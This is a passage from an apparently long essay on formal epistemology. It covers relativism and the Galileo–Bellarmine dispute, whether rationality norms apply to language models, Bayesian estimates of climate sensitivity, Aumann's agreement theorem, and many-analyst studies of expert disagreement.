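On the categorical view, evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever their goals, and nothing more basic explains this. It fits our judgments about Max and the blades of grass better than instrumentalism does. But it leaves the authority of evidence unexplained, so Hannon and Woodard look for an alternative.

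Sylvan offers part of an explanation by basing rationality on respecting truth rather than promoting it. Someone who respects her friends' secrets won't betray one to stop others from betraying five. Similarly, someone who respects the truth won't adopt a belief against her evidence to gain ten true beliefs. This explains what is wrong with the scientist's bargain, but someone who doesn't care about truth can still ask why she should respect it.

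The categorical view applies to any agent that has evidence and can form beliefs. It doesn't imply that one set of inference rules is right for every subject, so Norton could accept it too.

### Cardinal Bellarmine and Galileo

Relativists deny that any standard binds people independently of the standards they already accept. They often cite the dispute between Galileo, who used his telescope to argue that the Earth moves, and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who objected in 1615 that this contradicted Scripture. Richard Rorty argued in 1979 that we have no neutral way to show that Bellarmine's appeal to Scripture was unscientific. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian sets out the relativist's case and replies to it.

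The relativist's best argument is that rival standards can be defended only in a circle. Galileo could defend observation by pointing to its past successes, but he would need observation to know about them. Bellarmine could defend revelation by quoting Scripture. Both defences are circular, so we must accept both or reject both. The relativist concludes that a belief can be justified only relative to a system of standards, much as a ship moves only relative to something else. Permissivists don't go this far, because they still think some beliefs are rational, and not just relative to a system.

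Boghossian replies that Galileo and Bellarmine shared most of their standards. Bellarmine had to use his eyes to read Scripture, and he relied on observation and ordinary reasoning in daily life. If he rejected them only for the heavens, he needed a reason for the exception. Bellarmine himself wrote that if someone proved that the Earth moved, theologians would have to reconsider how they read the passages that seemed to deny it. Galileo could therefore argue with him on common ground.

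Boghossian also denies that we must defend our standards from a neutral position before using them. Everyone has to reason in some way, and we can reasonably rely on our own way until we have a good reason to doubt it. Meeting a coherent rival system with an impressive record might give us such a reason, but meeting someone with a different system doesn't automatically do so.

This is convincing about Bellarmine, but it won't help with every disagreement. The engineer who was sure that his machine would break down on day 1,001 has coherent beliefs, and nothing in his past observations counts against his prediction. Someone who rejects relativism has to say that the engineer's standards are worse, even if no argument could persuade the engineer of it. That position is uncomfortable but consistent, since a claim can be true without being provable to everyone.

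### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether such a program is rational, irrational or, like a toaster, arational, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to it. They assume for the sake of argument the disputed claim that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs.

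Hofweber and colleagues think that a model that has only learned to predict text is generally not required to be consistent. Its internal states are successful if they help it predict the text, even if they represent the world falsely. The text also contains many contradictions, so a model that reproduces them may be doing what its developers trained it to do. People, in contrast, learn from a world without contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues argue that our beliefs should be consistent because we aim to represent that world.

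Developers usually train a model further, often by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it to earn higher ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, the model's internal states can acquire the function of being true and become beliefs. A model might also have beliefs if it is suitably connected to the world through a camera, or if its developers deliberately chose true text for its training, rather than using text that merely happened to be true.

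They acknowledge that people reward what they think is true, which may be false. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, avoids some of this difficulty. A critic can still object that a thermometer's function is to show the right temperature, yet a broken one is faulty rather than irrational. The argument therefore depends on models having states enough like ours to count as beliefs. It also depends on truth being part of what makes something a belief, which Schnurr rejects.

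To apply the rules of probability, we also need a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model whether a claim *p* is true and compare the probabilities of its possible replies:

credence in *p* = probability of assenting / (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting)

Suppose a model, asked whether *p* is true, has a 60% chance of giving some form of "yes", a 20% chance of some form of "no", and a 20% chance of avoiding the question. Its credence in *p* is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If it is equally likely to assent or dissent when asked whether *p* is false, its credence in the negation is 0.5. The two credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.25 instead of 1. If the model aims at truth, Joyce's accuracy argument applies to it as it does to a person. The measure doesn't work for a model that lies, because its answers don't match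 its beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think conditionalization applied to the models of 2024, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Their reason is less convincing now that models search the web and run programs, then use the results to decide what to do next. Such results look much more like evidence, although that doesn't settle whether a model learns from them in the way conditionalization requires.

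Incoherent answers alone don't show whether a norm applies. People who ignore base rates are still bound by the rules of probability, if anyone is. A model's contradictory answers are harder to interpret, because they could be a failure of rationality or a successful imitation of contradictory text. To separate these explanations, Peter Hase and several of the same researchers trained a new model from scratch in 2024, using partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. The researchers also tested methods for changing a model's beliefs, and the results fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian agent would do.

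Hofweber and colleagues think the first result largely supports the view that rational norms influence models. But we would also expect a program that only imitates its training text to become less coherent as that text does. Either way, anyone who uses a model's forecasts has good reason to prefer coherent ones. For a pragmatist such as Caticha, that may be reason enough to build models that obey the rules of probability, whether or not they have beliefs.

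## A scientific case: estimating how much the climate will warm

Climate scientists have used the rules of probability to estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity, which nobody can measure directly. It is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm, on average, if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed at that level. In 1979 a US report proposed a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, without giving a probability that the true value lay inside it. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range a probability of at least 66%.

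When scientists say that climate sensitivity is probably below 4.5°C, they are expressing a degree of belief. An insurer can count fires to estimate how often houses burn down, but nobody can estimate climate sensitivity this way, because there is only one Earth and its carbon dioxide hasn't yet doubled. Even in a computer model, the climate takes more than 1,000 simulated years to settle. The sensitivity is also a fixed fact about the planet, so it has no frequency to count.

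In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) set out to determine what that degree of belief should be. The 25 scientists estimated a quantity closely related to equilibrium sensitivity, based on the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. In climate models, equilibrium sensitivity is about 6% higher than this quantity on average.

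### Three lines of evidence

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts of extra heat for each square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it sends an extra 4 watts back to space. The sensitivity therefore depends on how much more heat escapes for each degree of warming:

sensitivity = 4.0 / extra heat lost per degree

The first line of evidence is what scientists know about the physical processes that control this heat loss. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Changes in clouds are harder to predict. Sherwood and colleagues assessed six such feedbacks separately, using satellite observations, detailed simulations and basic physics. Together, the six feedbacks imply a heat loss of 1.30 watts per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

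Dividing 4.0 by 1.30 gives a sensitivity of about 3.1°C. A heat loss one standard deviation higher gives 2.3°C, and one standard deviation lower gives 4.7°C. Equal errors in the heat loss therefore have unequal effects on the sensitivity, which is one reason high sensitivities are harder to rule out than low ones.

The second line of evidence is the warming of about 1°C since the nineteenth century. It is hard to interpret because we don't know exactly how much extra heat caused it. Pollution has also added aerosols to the air, tiny particles that mostly cool the planet, and the size of this effect is very uncertain. The pattern of warming matters too, because recent warming has been weak in some parts of the Pacific where models project more warming later, and this has probably helped the planet lose heat.

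In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2025), who both worked on the 2020 assessment, show how much this pattern affects the result. If they ignore the pattern, the historical record best fits a heat loss of 1.53 watts per degree, or a sensitivity of about 2.6°C. With the 2020 assessment's correction for the pattern, the best fit is 1.0 watt per degree, or 4°C.

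Past climates provide the third line of evidence. About 20,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, the world was roughly 5°C colder. Large ice sheets reflected more sunlight, and the air held less carbon dioxide. Sherwood and colleagues put the total reduction in heat at 8.43 watts per square metre. At the same ratio, 4 watts would change the temperature by about 2.4°C. After adjusting for differences between cold and warm climates, they found that a sensitivity of about 2.5°C best fits the cold periods. For a warm period about 3 million years ago, the best fit is 3.2°C.

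### Combining the evidence

For each line of evidence, Sherwood and colleagues calculated a likelihood, which measures how well each possible sensitivity fits that evidence. They then multiplied the likelihoods and combined the result with a prior using Bayes' rule, much as the engineer did with two alarms.

Separate estimates can differ and still narrow the range when combined. If one line of evidence shows that the sensitivity is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4°C, it must be between 3 and 4°C. Several weak constraints can also combine into a strong one. On a scale where the best-fitting value scores 1, a sensitivity of 6°C scores about 0.35 on the evidence from cold periods and 0.4 on the evidence from the warm period. Neither score rules out 6°C, but their product is only 0.14.

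The main calculation gave a median of 3.1°C. There is a 66% probability that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and a 90% probability that it is between 2.3 and 4.7°C. Sherwood and colleagues then repeated the calculation with different assumptions:

| Calculation | Median (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Prior spread evenly over sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
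| Without physical processes | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without past climates | 3.3 | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Without physical processes, and with the even prior | 3.7 | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |
| More allowance for surprising values | 3.1 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |

The bottom of the 90% range is always between 2.0 and 2.4°C, while the top varies from 4.6 to 6.9°C. The case against a very low sensitivity therefore doesn't depend much on any one of these choices, but the case against a very high one does. Sherwood and colleagues considered it too extreme to discard everything known about physical processes. To see how far reasonable assumptions could move the result, they tried the even prior and also left out the historical record, the cold periods or the warm period, one at a time. In all these calculations, the 66% range stayed between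 2.3 and 4.5°C, and the 90% range between 2.0 and 5.7°C. Leaving out all the past climates together, as in the table, gives wider ranges.

### Where judgement entered

The rules of probability ensured that the scientists' beliefs about clouds, ice ages and recent warming were consistent with their beliefs about climate sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues describe this as an objective part of a method that also has subjective parts, such as the choice of prior. The prior hardly matters when evidence is very strong, but they acknowledge that the evidence about climate sensitivity isn't that strong.

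Their main prior spread belief evenly over the possible strengths of each feedback. As with the pump's flow rate and filling time, this isn't the same as spreading belief evenly over the sensitivity itself. The main prior makes a sensitivity between 2 and 4°C three times as probable as one between 4 and 6°C, while an even spread over sensitivity makes them equally probable. Sherwood and colleagues preferred the main prior because, to spread belief evenly over sensitivity, they had to assume in advance that the feedbacks tend to cancel out. A discovery about ice would then change their beliefs about clouds, although they had no evidence that the two were connected. This is a good reason to prefer the main prior, but it depends on thinking about the problem in terms of separate feedbacks.

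Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that errors in one line of evidence are independent of errors in the others. Suppose two thermometers work in different ways, and each has a standard error of 2°C. If both give the same reading, the combined standard error falls to 1.4°C. But reading one thermometer twice doesn't help if it makes the same error both times.

Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that the lines of evidence might share. The most serious candidate was the pattern of warming in the Pacific. If this pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide that the models have missed, both the physical evidence and the historical record overestimate sensitivity. Using only those two lines of evidence, the 90% range is 2.2 to 6.9°C if their errors are independent, and 2.1 to 7.4°C if they share this one. The change is small because each line also has larger errors of its own.

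This test covers only an error that somebody had already thought of. Sherwood and colleagues argue that an unknown process strong enough to matter would probably have shown up in more than one line of evidence, unless a second surprise hid it. They also tried distributions with fatter tails, which give more probability to values far from the best estimate, and the ranges widened only slightly. These precautions are sensible, but no calculation can include every mistake its designers might have made. Sherwood and colleagues advise more caution about the 90% ranges than the 66% ranges, and consider a good qualitative understanding of the evidence at least as important as the probabilities.

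Sherwood and colleagues also had to decide what counted as evidence. Some researchers look for features of today's climate that are related to sensitivity across climate models, then observe those features to estimate the real sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues examined 17 such relationships, which suggested an average sensitivity of 3.6°C. They left these out of the main calculation, partly because they couldn't tell how independent they were of the other evidence. An earlier study had also found that four out of five relationships discovered in older models failed in newer ones. Including the 17 relationships would have raised the 66% range by only 0.1°C.

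Even the basic measurements can require judgement. Marvel and Webb compare the 2020 assessment's figures for the last ice age with those from another 2020 study, by Jessica Tierney and colleagues. The assessment estimated a cooling of 5°C, with a 95% range of 3 to 7°C. Tierney and colleagues estimated 6.1°C, with a range of only 5.7 to 6.5°C, and a different reduction in heat. Using the same simple model and the same prior, Marvel and Webb get a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 1.17 to 3.69°C from the first set and 2.61 to 4.72°C from the second. They warn that the second set may be too cold and too precise because it relies on a single climate model.

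*Review of "Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity"* (2024) recommends that Marvel and Webb describe their probabilities in objective rather than subjective terms, and notes that this wouldn't change their equations or results. The change also wouldn't settle which ice-age figures or which prior to use.

### How the IPCC reports uncertainty

Few people who read about climate change will look at a probability distribution, so the IPCC translates results into standard phrases. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give these meanings:

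| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. When the IPCC called the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C "likely" in 2013, the probability could therefore have been well above 66%. Sherwood and colleagues later gave that range a probability of 93% in their main calculation and at least 82% in the alternatives they considered plausible.

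A separate scale describes confidence in a finding in words, from very low to very high. According to *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC* (Jebeile and Drouet, 2014), the rating takes account of the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. It also depends on the degree of agreement.

In its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC used both scales for climate sensitivity. Its best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It has high confidence in the lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C. Marvel and Webb explain that confidence in the upper limit was lower largely because the lines of evidence, assessed one at a time, did not all support the same upper limit. Unlike the 2020 assessment, the IPCC report didn't combine them in a single Bayesian calculation.

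A confidence rating can show readers how easily new evidence would change a probability, which they can't learn from the probability alone. Ada, who began with no particular expectations about a coin, gave heads a probability of 50% both before she saw any tosses and after seeing 500 heads in 1,000. Ten heads in a row would have raised the first figure to 92%, but would raise the second only to 50.5%. Medium confidence in a probability may still seem strange, because an ideal agent who doubted the evidence for the upper limit would already have given more probability to values above it. The rating is useful because two agents can give those values the same probability and still differ in how much new evidence would change it.

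Readers don't always interpret the likelihood terms as intended. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The estimates matched the definitions better when the sentences gave the numerical range beside the term. This held across countries and languages, which suggests that the IPCC could reduce the problem by printing the numbers.

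### Whether a single probability hides too much

Analysts call uncertainty deep when they don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes a system or how probable its possible outcomes are. Critics object that a single probability hides this uncertainty. Someone designing a sea wall might read that there is a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.7°C and think the figure is as reliable as the odds at a casino. But with a different prior, that threshold rises to 5.7°C. Norton's doubts about whether one number can represent a belief seem especially relevant here. The critics think scientists should report a set of probability distributions and admit that they can't choose between them on the evidence.

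The objection becomes stronger when lines of evidence conflict. Suppose our two thermometers read 5°C and 16°C. If we assume both are working and their errors are independent, multiplying the likelihoods gives an estimate of 10.5°C with an error of 1.4°C, the same error as if both had read 10.5°C. Most people would instead suspect that one was broken. Marvel and Webb call the similar difficulty with climate evidence the "Twin Peaks" problem. When two lines of evidence overlap only slightly, the calculation can produce a narrow range even though the conflict suggests something is wrong with the model.

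Marvel and Webb reply that every statistical analysis depends on prior knowledge and a model, whether or not the analyst says so. The Bayesian method at least makes these choices visible, so others can challenge them. It can also treat the choice of model as uncertain and average the models' results, with weights updated by Bayes' rule, as in a mixture of predictors.

They illustrate this with two models of the last ice age. The simpler one assumes that feedbacks were as strong then as they will be in a warmer world, while the other allows their strength to differ. The 2020 assessment's figures for the ice age, together with the historical record, favour the second model by a factor of 1.33. With the figures from Tierney and colleagues, the factor is 0.93, which slightly favours the simpler model. Neither factor would shift the models' probabilities much, so the average would depend heavily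 on their prior probabilities. It would also leave out any model that nobody had proposed.

This reply shows that the Bayesian method can represent disagreement about models, but it doesn't eliminate the deep uncertainty, because people can also disagree about the weights. Someone who has to choose the height of a sea wall may still need one set of probabilities to compare the options, but giving them only the main calculation would be unwise. The table of alternative results is more useful because it shows that a sensitivity below 2°C is improbable on all of these assumptions, while the risk of a very high sensitivity depends on which assumptions we accept.

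### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work makes a low sensitivity less plausible. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published a 2025 study in *Science* on the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it loses. According to the blog post *Climate Sensitivity*, models with low sensitivity don't reproduce the observed trend in this imbalance from 2001 to 2023. A 2026 preprint by Gergana Gyuleva and three colleagues also points to a higher sensitivity. According to an article in an activist newsletter, *Just when you thought it couldn't get worse* (Connor, 2026), they found that natural variations had held down surface warming, which led earlier studies to underestimate how sensitive the climate is.

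We should not count these as two fully independent results, since the preprint also refers to trends in the energy imbalance. It also concerns the transient response, which is the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise. This is related to, but different from, the long-run sensitivity.

Other studies give less reason to raise the estimate. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) conclude from observations of ice in clouds that climate sensitivity is moderate (*Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*). Marvel and Webb note that the 2020 assessment corrected for the pattern of warming using the dataset that gives the largest correction, so the sensitivity it inferred from the historical record may be too high. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) identifies two limits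 on what scientists can learn about feedbacks from simulations whose sea-surface temperatures are set in advance.

Estimates from the last ice age also still differ. *Climate Sensitivity* contrasts a 2023 estimate of 4.8 ± 1.2°C by James Hansen and colleagues with a 2024 range of 2.1 to 4.1°C by Cooper and colleagues. Only the second study corrected for the geographical pattern of ice-age temperatures.

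These results strengthen the case against values near 2°C, but they don't justify changing the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. To revise it, scientists would have to combine the new studies with the older evidence and work out which errors they share. Marvel and Webb don't offer a new range, but they recommend that the organisers of the next assessment agree in advance on how to combine published studies and which models to consider, and then ask experts to state their priors openly.

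## What happens when experts share evidence and still disagree

The theorem on merging of opinion concerns only the long run. Experts have limited time, so they try to reach agreement by exchanging data, arguments and conclusions. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under strict conditions, exchanging conclusions alone is enough for them to agree.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) shows in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior but different information, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by saying them aloud.

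Suppose two people share Ada's prior, which spreads belief evenly over a coin's possible chances of heads, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads believes to degree 2/3 that the next toss will land heads, and the one who sees tails believes it to degree 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both return to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if they don't know how many tosses the other has seen. A figure of 2/3 could come from one head, or from three heads and one tail. Each person may give more weight to their own tosses, and they may still differ after the first announcement. Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising and announcing their figures until they agree.

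Two people can know each other's degrees of belief and still disagree. Aumann gives an abstract example, which we can illustrate with a machine that has one of four equally likely faults, W, X, Y or Z. Only W and Z are expensive to repair. Nina's test shows whether the fault is among W and X or among Y and Z. Omar's test shows only whether it is Z. The fault is W. Nina knows that it is W or X, so she believes to degree 1/2 that the repair will be expensive. Omar has ruled out only Z, so he believes it to degree 1/3.

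Each can work out the other's figure. Nina knows that Omar must have ruled out Z, and Omar knows that Nina is at 1/2 whatever her test showed. But Omar can't be sure that Nina knows his figure, because if the fault were Y, she couldn't tell whether he had found Z.

Omar now announces 1/3. Nina learns nothing new from this and replies that she is still at 1/2. If the fault had been Y, she would have used his announcement to rule out Z, leaving only Y, and dropped to 0. So Omar can rule out Y as well and moves to 1/2.

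The proof starts with a set of possibilities that both people know contains the truth and within which neither person's credence in the event varies. Such a set exists whenever both credences are common knowledge. Nina's information divides the set into groups. Her credence is the same in every group, so it must equal the probability of the event given the whole set. The same is true of Omar's. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so their credences must match.

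Economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that someone's opinion can be a powerful summary of everything that person knows. It is much less useful if we don't know the prior behind it, or if we suspect that the person has reasoned badly.

The most controversial assumption is the common prior. Aumann takes it from John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. His view is very close to uniqueness. Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, which might count against Harsanyi, but he doesn't think this settles the matter, since each may suspect the other of the systematic errors that Kahneman and Tversky described.

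Real experts also rarely state exact credences, and nobody is sure that everyone else conditionalizes. A lasting disagreement therefore shows that at least one of Aumann's assumptions is false, but not which one.

### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

Researchers have tested how much people disagree when they all have the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated skin tone from photographs, where available.

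The teams reported their results as odds ratios, or the organisers converted them. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 1.31, the median result, means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and the other nine found no significant effect.

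The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates were very imprecise, and the 95% interval for the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Twenty-five of the 29 estimates were between 0.96 and 1.48. Still, someone who saw only one team's report would have had about a 31% chance of reading that there was no significant effect.

The teams modelled the same data differently, using 21 combinations of control variables such as a player's position or height. Team leaders' initial opinions did not correlate significantly with their teams' results, although with only 29 teams the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Results varied about as much among teams with more statistical expertise as among the others, and the approaches that other analysts rated highly gave similar results to those they rated poorly.

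Silberzahn and colleagues also asked the team leaders four times how likely they thought the effect was, on a scale from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely):

| When they answered | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving the data | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| After submitting their approach | −0.61 | 0.88 |
| With their final report | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| After discussing everyone's results | 0.75 | 0.70 |

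The leaders' opinions differed most when each was relying mainly on their own team's analysis, and moved closer together once everyone had seen all the results.

### Seventy-three teams and a vaguer question

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as pensions and health care. The organisers promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

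Seventy-one of the teams produced numerical results, from 1,253 statistical models. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12.

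Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They identified 166 features of the models and the teams and used the 107 that at least three teams shared. The design choices they identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Overall, 95.2% remained unexplained.

Differences in the estimates must come from differences in the teams' calculations, so the results weren't random. But there were too few teams to measure the effect of every combination of choices, and the analysis left out 59 features that only one or two teams had.

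The teams may also have been answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the data included several measures of immigration and six of support for policies on matters as different as housing and unemployment. Immigration could affect support for one policy and not another. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that careful hypotheses matter, but say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

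It is also unclear whether the researchers' politics affected their results. The 2022 study found no such effect. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined the same teams and found that those who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than those who opposed it. They argue that the earlier analysis hid this difference because it held the teams' choices of model constant, and politics influenced the results through those choices. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

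In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reply that a coding error had excluded data from four teams that didn't fit the pattern. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau dispute this in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. A small error in preparing the data may have mattered as much as anyone's prior, and even researchers who have the teams' original results disagree about why those results differed.

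Neither project chose a typical question. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* is more representative because it used 100 published studies, sampled at random within categories. At least five analysts reexamined one claim from each study. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes were much less stable, with only 34% of estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

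### Analysts without careers or politics

AI programs can now do such analyses, so researchers can change one thing about the analyst and keep everything else the same. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three data sets, including the one about red cards. They told the models exactly which quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses as invalid, but the results of the rest still varied widely. On a question about television news and political opinions, the valid estimates ranged from negative to positive.

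Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave the models. Telling a model that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while telling it to look for supporting results made a much larger one. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, under the instructions that most encouraged a search for support than under the most sceptical ones. An instruction isn't the same as a prior, but this suggests that what analysts are trying to find can affect their conclusions more than what they expect to find.

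In another experiment, a single choice of measure explained up to 95% of the variation in results, depending on the hypothesis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 AI agents that studied the same stock exchange data. Asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both answers can be correct, since the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls if the average price goes up.

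### Four months of argument about human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament dealt with questions that no data set could answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

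Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the other group, especially about artificial intelligence. The participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group moved the other much.

Under Bayes' rule, closing this gap would not take very strong evidence. Moving from 1% to 6% means multiplying the odds by about 6.3, and in the engineer's case the alarm multiplied the odds by 18. If the superforecasters had thought the specialists' arguments justified even half that factor, they would have moved past 6%. So they must have thought the arguments weak, or have already taken them into account.

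Short-term accuracy doesn't show which group was right. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The specialists and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy scores. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. The specialists did worse on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

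Participants' accuracy on these questions also didn't correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk. This makes it harder to blame the disagreement on one side being worse at forecasting in general. Differences in priors seem a more likely explanation, including how much each person trusts arguments about events that have never happened. But the tournament didn't measure priors separately, and someone who predicts the price of hydrogen well can still reason badly about extinction.

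### The debate on the origin of COVID-19

Using Bayes' rule explicitly doesn't guarantee agreement either. Rootclaim, an organisation that publishes probability calculations on disputed questions, concluded that the virus that causes COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory. Its founder, Saar Wilf, staked $100,000 on a public debate with Peter Miller, who argued that the virus had passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan. Both used Bayesian reasoning and discussed largely the same evidence. In 2024 the two judges ruled for Miller, but Rootclaim kept its conclusion.

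One of the main pieces of evidence was the cluster of early known cases around the market. Miller thought it strongly suggested that the outbreak began there. Rootclaim answered that a crowded market is a likely place for a virus to spread after arriving from somewhere else, and that doctors may have found more cases there because they were looking there.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two analysts agree there was a 50% chance of such a cluster if the virus came from animals at the market. One thinks the chance after a laboratory escape would be 1 in 10,000, and the other thinks 1 in 20. The first multiplies the odds in favour of the market by 5,000, and the second by 10. They have the same information about the cluster and apply the same rule, but they have different models of how an outbreak spreads and how doctors find cases.

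Such differences grow when analysts combine many items of evidence. If two people differ by a factor of five on each of six items, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of more than 15,000. The items may also share errors, as the lines of climate evidence might. For example, if doctors searched too narrowly around the market, the mistake could affect several items.

Analysts like these may differ in their priors or in how they model the evidence, and it is hard to tell which. For an ideal Bayesian the two are not sharply distinct, because a complete prior includes the probability of every possible observation under each hypothesis. In practice people invent many of these probabilities only after seeing the evidence, which gives them more opportunity to favour the answer they expected.

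### What this means for uniqueness

None of these disagreements refutes uniqueness for ideal agents. The teams shared a data set, but not everything they had learned about soccer, immigration or statistics. They also had limited time, and some made mistakes.

A team's estimate is also distinct from its belief. An ideal agent with the red-card data would average over many models instead of choosing one. The 29 estimates are closer to inputs for that average than to rival conclusions, and the team leaders' beliefs moved closer together after they had seen all the estimates.

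These results give little support to either permissivists or their opponents. People might agree after discussion because they recognise the right answer, or because they give in to the majority. In the experiment with stock exchange data, written reviews from other AI agents hardly changed the spread of results. When the agents saw the five highest-rated papers, the spread collapsed because the agents imitated those papers. Agreement from imitation gives us no additional reason to believe the result.

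The studies are more informative about how far to trust a single expert. If competent analysts often reach different estimates from the same data, a reader who has seen only one analysis should be less confident than its reported margin of error suggests. This is true whether or not there is a uniquely correct answer.

### What narrows the gaps

Some disagreements disappear when people state the question precisely. Growth of 6.1% in dollars and a fall of 4.6% in shares don't conflict, because they measure different things. But a precise question isn't always enough. The analyses by Bertran and colleagues varied even though they were all meant to estimate the same quantity.

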